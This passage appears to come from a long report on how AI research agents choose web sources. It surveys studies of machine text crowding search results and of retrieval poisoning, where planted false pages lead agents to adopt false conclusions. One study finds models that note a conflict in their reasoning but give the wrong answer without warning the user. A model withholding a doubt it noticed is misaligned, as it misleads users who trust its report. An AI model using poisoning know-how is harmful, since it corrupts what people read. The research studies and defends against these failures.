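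Finally, every merged page drew on the ten originals, so there was only one generation of copying. On the web, someone can publish an answer based on machine-made pages, and a search engine can then return it to the next model.

### When copies feed on copies

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this loop two years earlier, using 200 questions from each of four sets, including PopQA. Five language models first answered every question from memory, and the researchers added the answers to a collection of human-written text. In later rounds, the models answered again using search results, and the researchers added those answers too.

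After the first addition, machine text filled 20% to 58% of BM25's top five results, depending on the question set, and 81% to 86% of the top five from BGE, an embedding retriever. Some of this is reasonable, since each machine text directly answered the question. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in every question set.

Between the first and last rounds, the share of questions with a correct answer somewhere in the top five results fell by about a fifth, but the models' accuracy stayed level, as it did in the NAVER experiment. These averages don't show that the results filled up with correct pages for questions the models answered correctly, while for questions they got wrong, pages with the right answer sank until the results almost never contained it. In early rounds, many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but very few changed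 in later rounds. A model that is wrong about a small town's history would stay wrong, with less and less in its search results to correct it.

The paper takes its title from a theory in communication research about people who keep quiet because their opinion seems unpopular. Here the human authors haven't changed their behaviour, but their pages have moved down the search results.

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) fully describes Graphite's simulations of repeated copying, which started from pages that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews had cited. Most of the 1,019 questions asked the models to compare items such as products or businesses. For those questions, Druck and Smith counted a simulation as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same items. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% collapsed.

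In one design, an article based on the model's own answer replaced one original page in each round. After the first replacement, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7% when such articles replaced all the pages at once. In the most realistic design, the new articles joined a pool and competed with the originals for retrieval, and 77.2% of comparison questions still collapsed. Which items survived depended partly on chance. When the question was about the best video games ever made, all ten of the first answers mentioned *Half-Life*, but by the tenth round none did.

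The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of collapse, because they add no new human-written pages. Druck and Smith also left out factual questions, where identical answers are desirable. For a question like the date of Alder Fork's flood, the danger is that all the answers give the same wrong year.

### Defences in the ranker

Using a language model as the ranker worked best against NAVER's false pages, but it takes a lot of computation because the model has to read every candidate page. Yu and colleagues consider it impractical for large search systems. On the original pages it scored only slightly better than BM25 (0.625 versus 0.613 out of 1), so the main benefit for a search company would be protection against false pages. The method is more practical for an agent, which already reads many pages and could use a language model to re-rank a short list from a search that needs less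 computation.

Another approach is to remove the preference for machine text. Huang, Bi and colleagues measured the average direction $n$ in which a passage's embedding moves when a language model rewrites it. They then subtracted the part of each page's embedding $v$ that points that way:

$$v'=v-\langle v,n\rangle\,n$$

Researchers have tried changing a retriever's training data so that the wrong passages it learns from are as polished as the right ones. This shrank the average bias from −0.097 to −0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the retriever became worse at finding relevant pages. Wang and colleagues instead estimate how much predictability raises a page's score and subtract that amount when ranking, which takes one short calculation per page and no retraining. Their method cut ANCE's average bias to 10% of its original size, but the other four retrievers kept 48% to 67% of theirs.

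These methods make a ranker neutral about who or what wrote a page, but no better at detecting false pages. In NAVER's merged-page test, they would have moved less accurate pages up. They make more sense on a niche topic, where a plainly written human source might otherwise rank below a smoother copy.

Yu and colleagues also suggest screening pages before they enter the index, using a "perplexity filter" to catch fluent text with few attributions and records of where a page's information came from. They tested neither idea. Detectors based on predictability have misclassified the Bible as machine-made, and a filter that also checked for attributions could still exclude a volunteer's local history page that cites no sources.

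Labels showing who wrote a page might help the model that reads it, but they can also bias the model. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* tested three models and found that telling them who wrote each document changed the quality of their attributions by 3% to 18%. The models could favour documents labelled as human-written, and anyone can put that label on a page.

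### Search engines' rules

Search companies can also penalise publishers. In March 2024, Google introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings (Google, 2024). The rule applies whether people or programs write the pages. In its guidance for site owners, Google accepts generative AI as a tool for research or for structuring original work, but warns against using it to mass-produce pages that add nothing for users.

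Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026) reported on 15 May that Google had changed the opening of its spam policy to cover AI Overviews and AI Mode. The sentence defining spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Gizmodo, it had not mentioned AI before. Google enforces the policy with automated systems and human reviewers, and can lower a site's ranking or remove the site from the results.

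Google's examples of abuse include running several sites to hide how many pages someone is producing. The three linked sites with 215,128 "best software" pages could fall under this rule if their owner meant to hide the connection. Another example is combining content from different pages "without adding value". NAVER's merged pages are harder to classify. A site that published thousands of them to win traffic would probably break the rule, but the merged pages gave the right answer more often than their source pages, which a reader could reasonably count as value.

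The policy targets manipulation, so an honest mistake doesn't break it. The genealogy blog with the wrong flood date could stay in Google's results, and so could a travel site that copied the date into its own article. Google's rules also apply only to its own results. An agent that searches through Brave or Bing depends on those search engines' rules and how well they are enforced.

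## How agents choose among sources

Source judgement is how an agent decides which of the pages returned by a search to open, believe and cite. Believing a page means letting its claims into the notes and the report. An agent with good source judgement can keep a false page out of its report even if the ranker put that page first, while an agent with poor judgement can pass over the best page in the results.

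An agent may cite a page after reading only the search snippet, or take a fact from one page and cite another that agrees. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) ran two agents 18 times each on a comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra opened official documents and searched inside them. The agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 could also open pages but never did, so it wrote all its reports from search results. The agents had different tools and settings, so the models may not explain the difference. Neither agent was a commercial research mode.

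### Relevance, signs of authority and reliability

A page is relevant if it addresses the question. Signs of authority are features that people associate with trustworthy sources, such as an official-sounding name, footnotes, an expert author or a large following. A page is reliable on a point if what it says about that point is likely to be true, usually because the writer was in a position to know and took care.

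Suppose a search for the Alder Fork flood returns a page called "The Flood That Moved a Library" from the Alder Fork Heritage Institute. The page is relevant and looks authoritative, with footnotes, a formal tone and an author with a doctorate. But neither the institute nor the author exists. A marketing firm generated the page with a language model, which took the wrong year, 1938, from the genealogy blog. The historical society's newsletter is a crooked scan with no named author, but it is the best source on the library's founding because its writers had the society's records.

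An agent can see relevance and signs of authority on the page, but it has to infer reliability from who wrote the page, how the writer could know what it claims, and whether independent sources agree. Signs of authority are useful evidence only while they are hard to fake, and a language model can add footnotes and formal prose to any text.

Pages of medium credibility are probably the hardest to judge. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tests agents on an artificial internet. In pilot runs, models struggled to tell medium-credibility sites from those of high or low credibility, so the main experiment excluded medium sites. Many pages about a small town would fall in that middle group.

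### Content farms ahead of better sources

In its June 2025 account of building Claude's research mode, Anthropic reports that human testers caught a problem its automated tests had missed. Early agents "consistently chose SEO-optimized content farms" over more authoritative sources ranked lower in the search results, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Content farms are sites that mass-produce articles to attract visitors from search engines.

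Anthropic reports that adding "source quality heuristics" (rules of thumb for judging sources) to the agents' prompts "helped resolve" the problem of agents choosing content farms, but it gives no figures for how often they did so before or after the change. Anthropic's LLM judge also scores whether a report uses primary sources, such as original documents and data, over weaker secondary ones.

Anthropic's testers mentioned personal blogs, which have few of the usual signs of authority, so they evidently judged authority by whether the writers knew their subject. A rule that favoured institutions would have replaced the content farms with official sites and still missed the blogs.

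Anthropic doesn't explain why the agents chose badly. The content farms ranked higher, and a web article is easier to load than a PDF. Sharma and Suchdev cite a benchmark in which agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly, which would also help any page near the top of the search results.

*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found similar choices in literature surveys by Google's and OpenAI's agents. The agents cited social media links beside peer-reviewed papers and relied mostly on existing surveys and summaries instead of the original research. The evaluation covered only a few reports, from products that have since changed.

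### The same few pages

In May 2026, three Cornell Tech researchers tested whether agents that run dozens of searches draw on a wide range of sources (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*). They ran 176 questions in 11 groups, such as how to cancel a cable subscription or which antivirus program to buy, through three free systems: STORM, its successor Co-STORM, and OmniThink, which expands a map of the topic as it searches. They then looked for user-written pages, defined as pages on eight large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia.

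These pages made up 16.7% to 23.4% of everything the systems retrieved, and the same ones kept returning. For a group of related questions $Q$, the researchers defined the recurrence of a page $u$ as the share of questions for which the agent retrieved it:

$$\rho(u) = \frac{\text{number of questions in } Q \text{ that retrieved } u}{\text{number of questions in } Q}$$

One YouTube video appeared for all 11 questions in OmniThink's product-comparison group, so its recurrence was 1. In STORM's runs, 48 user-written pages appeared for at least two questions about cancelling the cable service, but only one appeared for at least two questions about weight-loss supplements.

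The researchers also ran the questions through OpenAI's and Google's deep research agents, where they could see only the citations. The products differed widely:

| System | Share of citations to user-written pages | Citations to user-written pages | All citations in 176 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.4% | 3 | 748 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 12.1% | 623 | 5,157 |
| Co-STORM | 16.9% | 329 | 1,945 |
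| STORM | 18.6% | 924 | 4,956 |
| OmniThink | 18.9% | 81 | 428 |

OpenAI's agent cited about four pages per report and Gemini's about 29. OpenAI's 0.4% figure doesn't prove that its agent ignored user-written pages, because an agent can read a forum thread and cite something else. The figure also excludes personal blogs and small independent forums, which are outside the eight platforms. OpenAI's agent ran on a version of o4-mini, and the product has since moved to newer models.

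The questions also make recurrence look more common than it probably is. The researchers chose topics where people are likely to consult forums, and many questions in a group were rewordings of each other, so a consistent search engine should return some of the same pages. But the agents wrote their own queries, and these still led to the same places. This is almost inevitable on a niche topic. If only four pages mention Alder Fork's library, every search for it will return some of those four.

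In a simulation that did not alter the live web, the free systems often repeated misleading text in their reports when it was added to a single recurring page.

After retrieval, a model's choice of sources can narrow the evidence further. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from three companies random sets of 30 real papers and asked each to choose up to ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, changed the years and hid the journals and citation counts. All eleven models favored much the same small group of papers. A user who asks a second company's model for a wider selection may therefore get much the same papers.

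### Which features win a model's trust

Researchers can isolate the effect of a source's name by keeping the information the same and changing who it comes from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, place or product. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how much the probability of answer $A$ changed when they attached a source to each table:

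$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

On average across thousands of pairs, models followed government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. They also tended to follow newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed this order. When two social media accounts gave the same table and a government agency gave a different one, the models' preferences shifted by an average of 34 points towards the accounts, and all 13 models favoured them. When the researchers printed the table once and listed both accounts above it, the shift was only 6 points. When they printed it twice under a single account, the shift was 30 points. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of accounts giving it. If an agent reads both the Heritage Institute's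 page and a copy of it, the copy could make the agent more likely to accept the 1938 date without adding any evidence.

The models in this test had to answer immediately, without reasoning or looking further, so a research agent might do better. Most also rarely chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, although the tables gave them no good way to decide.

Well-known names also influence which sources agents choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani et al., 2026) tested 12 models on news stories, research papers and online shops. Some preferences were sensible, such as choosing papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health but 19% when it was computer vision. Others were hard to justify. Models often treated "established in" a certain year differently from the equivalent age in years, and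 GPT-4.1 Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its X handle. The researchers warn that someone could exploit this reliance by imitating a trusted name.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested whether such preferences affect real searches. They gave 12 models web search and 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. A judge that couldn't see the sources marked which requirements each result met. The researchers then showed each list in every rotation, so each result appeared once in each position.

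Each model favoured some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one more requirement than the other and the model selected only one. The typical model selected the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site, and 2% of the time when the sites were swapped. Hiding site names and web addresses weakened the preference, and models chose the same result more often when it was labelled with a favoured site's name.

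A preference for a known site may be reasonable, since the site's reputation may be evidence of qualities the judge's list left out, such as honest prices. But in a separate experiment, Song and colleagues created the same kind of preference for invented shops. They trained three small models on examples in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where both products were equally good.

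Models also rely more on the source when information is missing. When a product listing had no price, models sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by assuming it was cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Snippets about niche topics often leave out the fact the agent is looking for, so the agent may judge them by their web addresses, though the study did not test this.

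### Do models prefer AI-written text?

Embedding retrievers often rank machine-written text above human-written text, and the model that reads the results may favour it too. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models chose it for 89% of products, 78% of papers and 70% of films. People chose it for 36%, 61% and 58%, respectively.

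The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The models also didn't always favor machine-written text more than people did: with film summaries, models chose GPT-3.5's version 56% of the time, and people chose it 57% of the time.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the same data to test whether each model favoured its own writing. Across 21,828 choices, models picked their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the other results predicted, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have missed a preference smaller than about 3 points. Models therefore seem to share a preference for machine-written prose in general, so one well-written page could appeal to every company's agent. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of companies' visibility in AI answers, and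 so has a commercial interest in this question.

The order of the options also affected the model's choices. In half of the 27 runs with detailed records, position alone decided at least 40% of the items: the model picked the first text, or the second, in both orderings. This could hurt a low-ranked page even if its content is better.

Both descriptions in each choice were of the same item, so their facts didn't conflict. The choices suggest that polished machine prose has an advantage when an agent chooses which page to use, but they don't measure how often a model accepts a false date because the page is well written.

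### What each remedy costs

Suppose the mill owner's great-granddaughter posts a transcript of his will on Reddit, and it is the only page that gives the size of his bequest. The agent's possible sources are now the town's page, the newsletter, the newspaper column, the Reddit post, and two pages with the wrong flood date: the genealogy blog and the Heritage Institute. The usual remedies would have these effects:

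| Remedy | Pages with the wrong date | Facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Search only the town's official site | Removes both | The building's date, the donor, the size of the bequest and the year of the flood |
| Search only government sites and newspapers | Removes both | The building's date, the donor and the size of the bequest |
| Search a closed newspaper archive | Removes both | The founding, unless the archive has old reports of it |
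| Leave out the eight large user-written platforms | Removes neither | The size of the bequest |
| Tell the agent to prefer primary sources | Depends on its judgement | Depends on its judgement |

Lists of trusted sites are easy to use. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that users can limit a search to the sites they enter, or prioritize those sites while the agent still searches the whole web. A strict list works well for company accounts, where the user knows which sites publish them. But someone new to Alder Fork wouldn't know that the county has a historical society, so they couldn't list its site. Allaham and Diakopoulos also cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that publish misinformation, so a list of good newspapers may leave the agent with pages it can't open.

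A closed collection contains only documents that someone selected in advance, and few people can change it. OpenScholar, for example, searches a fixed set of academic papers. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page suggested connecting services that sell financial data, such as FactSet and PitchBook, especially when credibility and traceability matter. A closed collection keeps out pages that anyone can publish, but its owners have to update it, and it can still contain errors. It also covers only subjects that someone thought worth collecting. A county archive with searchable online records would be ideal for Alder Fork, but many small places don't have one.

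Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested the effect of leaving out user-written pages by blocking all eight platforms in Co-STORM. The number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and Co-STORM didn't search more to compensate. Report quality, which another model graded from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. The researchers still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, because their measures mostly reflect how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. On popular questions, the remaining pages probably contain most of the same information. In the Alder Fork example, blocking removes the only source for the bequest and leaves the Heritage Institute's page in place.

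Instructing a model how to choose sources doesn't remove any pages, but general instructions have little effect. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, and the models' choices hardly changed. Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its price, which changed the models' selections by about one point. Specific instructions worked better. In Khan and colleagues' shopping test, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%. When Song and colleagues told models that the shop they tended to avoid was usually cheap, the preference for the other shop fell by 7 to 23 points, but the researchers had to know in advance which shop the model was avoiding.

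Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and to ignore simple repetition, an instruction closer to what a research agent needs. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original order of sources. Combining extra training with a prompt about credibility worked better, reducing a small Gemma model's bias towards repeated social media claims by 78%.

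An instruction to prefer primary sources is fairly specific, and it suits niche topics better than a rule about institutions. Schuster and colleagues point out that an individual can be more credible than an institution. In a 1951 study, Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. But the agent still has to recognise a primary source. If a relative transcribes a will on Reddit, the will is the primary source, and the post is a copy in which the relative could have misread a figure. If the agent can't find the original, it should give the figure, say that it comes from a relative's transcript, and suggest checking the will at the county courthouse.

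For a niche topic, it is probably best to prioritise known good sites without blocking the rest, and to tell the agent to look for people who were in a position to know. This keeps the newsletter and the Reddit post available, but also the Heritage Institute's page, which the agent would have to recognise as unreliable.

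## What a false page does to a report

A false page harms a report only if the agent retrieves it and accepts its claims. In 2026, several teams tested whether agents accept such claims by adding false pages to the material the agents could find, without publishing anything on the open web. Agents often accepted the claims, even when one or two more searches would have found better evidence.

### One false article among thousands

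In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to build four artificial webs with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The laws, companies and court cases in the articles are invented, so a model can't have learned about them in training. As a further check, they asked GPT-5 each question four times without tools and dropped any that it got right at least twice, which left 587 questions.

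The agents could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. Their prompt warned that some articles might contain fabrications and told them to compare sources. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article, written for that question, at the top of the first set of search results. The true articles stayed available.

| Model | Correct with normal results | Correct with one false article on top |
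|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition, so their results reveal nothing about false articles.

One question asked for the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million and said the lower figure was left over from an early draft. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

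The false article hardly changed how much the agents searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without it and 6.61 with it. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. They answered only 50 questions from one of the four webs, but their scores are enough to show that the questions were answerable. Without the false article, GPT-5 scored 33 points lower than people did, so it had trouble piecing together the true answers even when it wasn't being misled.

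### False conclusions in full reports

Shah and Ozgur graded short answers, while Zhu and colleagues tested full reports. They used a system called MisKnow-Agent to generate a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, along with documents supporting it. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is unknown. The false conclusion is that a well-known chemistry program has a new feature that solves the problem automatically, but the program has no such feature. The researchers checked every false conclusion against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed research, and kept 5,933 documents.

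The false-conclusion adoption rate is the share of finished reports that endorse the false conclusion as their own. Reports that only mention, quote or refute the conclusion don't count as adopting it. An LLM judge classified the reports and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

Zhu and colleagues ran DeerFlow and WebThinker on three language models each. With no false documents, none of the reports adopted the false conclusions, which is unsurprising given how specific they were. With one false document available, the average adoption rate was 54.7%. The rate was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five, so extra documents added little.

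The rate is the product of two others. Let $e$ be the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved at least one false document, and $a$ the share of those tasks in which the report adopted the conclusion:

$$\text{adoption rate} = e \times a$$

The table gives both for the researchers' standard setting, with three documents that look like papers from prestigious institutions.

| Agent | Language model | Retrieved a false document ($e$) | Then adopted it ($a$) | Adoption rate |
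|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker | Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker | Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| WebThinker | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| DeerFlow | Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow | Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker did better than DeerFlow mainly because WebThinker's searches returned the false documents less often. With Qwen, both agents found them almost every time, but WebThinker rejected them more often. The difference between the agents was statistically significant only with Intern-S1-Pro. A more capable language model didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V4 Pro had the highest score of the three models on a general intelligence index, but also the highest adoption rate in WebThinker.

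### Timing, position and appearance

The point at which a false document arrived mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. The average adoption rate was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when they appeared in the last search before writing. After an early encounter, the agent still has time to find better evidence or drop the claim from its notes. WebThinker's adoption rate was much lower than DeerFlow's when the documents came first (27.7% compared with 53.3%), but slightly higher when they came last (87.7% compared with 83.3%). WebThinker therefore seems to lose or replace false material during research rather than reject it when writing. Part of the effect may simply be that documents added to the last search are certain to be in front of the agent when it starts to write.

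The position of the false documents in the list of results hardly affected adoption, which was 66.2% when they were at the front, 65.5% when they were spread through the list and 64.5% when they were at the back. Shah and Ozgur suspected that agents treat the top result as the most trustworthy, but they tested only that position. If an agent reads the whole first page of results, a false document seems able to mislead it from anywhere on that page.

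Zhu and colleagues also varied the apparent publisher and the style of the documents. They ran these tests on Gemini Deep Research too. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files while its web search stayed on.

| Document | Adoption, average of the six open set-ups | Adoption, Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
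| Paper, medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high-authority publisher | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-authority publisher | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high-authority publisher | 37.5% | 28% |

The authority tests changed only the publisher's name and web address, so the open agents relied heavily on the text itself. The styles also differed in length and detail, and a paper may be more persuasive than a post partly because it contains more supporting figures. Gemini's 8% is the study's best sign that an agent can discount a weak publisher. Gemini was also less affected by a single document, with an adoption rate of 27% for one and 54% for three. But an agent may treat a file from its user differently from a page it found itself.

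In Alder Fork, these preferences would lead agents away from the truth. The Heritage Institute's page, with its footnotes and official-sounding name, resembles the documents that agents adopted most often, while the only source for the mill owner's bequest is a Reddit post.

### Why models accept pages they can identify as false

Before using a document, Zhu and colleagues had five language models with web search judge whether its central claims were true. They kept the document only if all five called it false, and otherwise had it rewritten and checked again. Three of the five models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, also ran the agents. DeepSeek-V4 Pro called every document they kept false when asked about it separately, but adopted the documents' conclusions in 60% to 65% of its reports.

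The checkers' perfect score is partly a result of this selection, and it doesn't show how often they would have called a true document false. It does show that the models could reject these particular documents. But a checker is given one document and asked whether its claims are real, while an agent is given a question about catalysts and dozens of documents, and its instructions don't identify the false one.

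Agents also tend to stop once they have an answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes 100 tasks that require an agent to assemble an answer from several records. One asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the right supplier. The researchers then added one false summary that named a different one.

| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it |
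|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

With the false summary present, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every run, but it averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1 without the summary. It collected a complete chain of records in 16 runs, down from 45. When given all the records and the false summary at once, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. It could therefore work out which source was wrong, but it usually stopped searching before it had the evidence to do so. The false summary also had an advantage because it stated its answer outright. Replacing one chain of records with a page that stated the true answer just as directly raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 63 out of 100.

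The same paper shows why a larger search budget may not help. Suppose an agent has read a false claim, needs $m$ more searches to find the evidence against it, and has a probability $s$ of stopping before each one. If every search succeeds and the agent always accepts the evidence once it has all of it, the probability that it adopts the false claim is

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

With $s=0.2$ and $m=4$, the result is 59%. Allowing the agent 100 searches changes nothing, because the agent ends the run itself.

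Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) saw the same behaviour in *EchoSpec* when they added eight copies of a claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages. The agent Search-R1 cut its searches from 2.49 to about 1.9 per question, whether the copied claim was true or false. Agents switched to the false answer on questions they had answered correctly without the copies 25% to 34% of the time if they had retrieved the original source, and 70% to 85% of the time if they hadn't. All the models were small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

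The false page's appearance has some effect too. *DRNOISE* tested GPT-5.4 on tasks it had previously solved. The model gave the planted answer on 84.0% of them when the false summary looked like a trade magazine's review, 82.7% when it looked like an official audit, and 54.3% when it looked like an anonymous forum post. The forum post was also worded more cautiously, so its appearance may not explain the whole difference.

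An agent can also lose track of where a claim came from. If it reads the genealogy blog and records only "flood, 1938", the step that writes the report can't tell that the date came from a weak source. *LaunderBench* (2026) uses the term "citation laundering" for a related error, in which an agent treats every mention of a claim as first-hand evidence, even though the sources repeated it from one another in a chain or a circle. Lost sources can't be the main explanation for Zhu and colleagues' results, though, because DeerFlow passes the retrieved documents on to its writer and still adopted more false conclusions than WebThinker (67% compared with 55%).

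A model sometimes notices a problem with a false claim and repeats it anyway. Yang, Song and colleagues (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 2026) replaced the correct answer in search results with a plausible wrong one and tested 14 models. On average, the models gave the wrong answer in 68.0% of the cases where it appeared in their results. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. Across the search test and a similar one with a calculator-like tool, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated wrong values contained a warning.

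### True pages that answer a different question

Accurate pages can also lead to a false report. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, added accurate pages that answered a question close to the one the agent was researching. In their example, the agent has to find which film officially won Best Picture, and a page correctly names the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. An agent that doesn't notice the difference gives the wrong film and has a reliable source for it.

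The added pages lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average across three language models and four question sets. The largest drop was 17.3 points, for Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on XBench, where it gave the neighbouring question's answer in 27% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same questions, probably because it ignored most of the added pages. In a sample of 100 runs for each model, Tongyi opened at least one added page in 74 runs and Gemini in 2. On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, because a true fact about a neighbouring question can also be a clue.

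Timing mattered here as well. Tongyi gave the neighbouring answer in 9% of runs when the page appeared early and 15% when it appeared late.

On niche topics, an agent can easily answer a neighbouring question by mistake, because that may be the only one anyone has answered online. If someone asks when the people of Alder Fork could first borrow books and the agent finds only a page on the library building, it may answer 1914, which is three years too late. The link works and the page is accurate, so a fact-checker who checked only the page would find nothing wrong.

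### Knowing when to decline

When all the evidence is bad, the best response may be to give no answer. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested this by replacing the search engine with a program that wrote one document for each query. They could set how often the documents looked trustworthy, were relevant and contained true facts. They ran 12 systems on 400 questions, half from BrowseComp-Plus and half from HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia.

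When every document was relevant but false, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Systems without search also answered many of these questions, so the correct answers probably came from parametric memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers the models don't remember, accuracy fell almost to zero. An agent researching a niche topic also has no remembered answers to rely on when the pages it finds are false.

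False documents were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. An open model called DR-Tulu answered wrongly in 33.8% of runs when every document was irrelevant and in 59.1% when every document was false. Unreliable-looking sources had less effect. Search-R1 got 78% to 80% right whether or not the documents carried addresses from a list of fake and misleading sites. Those documents contained true facts, so using them wasn't a mistake, but the result suggests that Search-R1 ignores the source. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini used all 100 of its searches in 62.7% of runs when the sources looked untrustworthy and in 32.0% when they looked sound, apparently because it kept looking for better ones.

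Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish an agent that declines from one that confidently gives a false answer, so Rousseau and colleagues proposed a score for each run:

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{correct answer}\\ 1-\rho & \text{declined, or ran out of searches}\\ 0 & \text{wrong or incomplete answer}\end{cases}$$

$\rho$ is the share of documents that looked trustworthy times the share that were relevant times the share that were true. Declining to answer therefore earns full credit when the evidence is worthless and none when it is perfect. Averaged over the three worst conditions, GPT-5 nano at medium effort was correct 41% of the time and scored 0.84. Search-R1 was correct 35% of the time but scored only 0.37, because most of its other answers were confidently wrong.

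The tests were simpler than real research. Each search returned one document, and the false documents didn't agree with each other, so an agent that searched repeatedly could look for the answer that stayed the same. False pages that copy one another would remove that clue.

### Four kinds of error

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in a research run into four kinds, whose initials spell PING.

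| Error | What goes wrong | In the Alder Fork example |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | A later step builds on an earlier unsupported claim | The agent assumes a Carnegie grant, then searches for its amount |
| Intent | The agent ignores part of the request or drifts away from it | The user asks why the library moved, and the plan covers only its founding |
| Noise-induced | The agent finds useful evidence but neglects it | The agent opens the newspaper column but dates the flood from the blog |
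| Grounding | The retrieved pages don't support a claim, or the agent cites the wrong one | The report cites the town's page for the 1914 building |

The researchers reconstructed runs by six agents from the steps the products display. They chose most of the 100 questions because two open-source agents had made many errors on them, and they altered 25 of the 100 so that no correct answer existed. The rates are therefore higher than a typical user would see. The figures for neglected evidence run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent ignored its most valuable material as thoroughly as possible.

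| Agent | Claims with a grounding error | Neglected evidence | Parts of the request ignored | Steps built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 22.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 22.1% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 22.0% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 22.8% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 27.7% | 0.48 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Salesforce | 32.0% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

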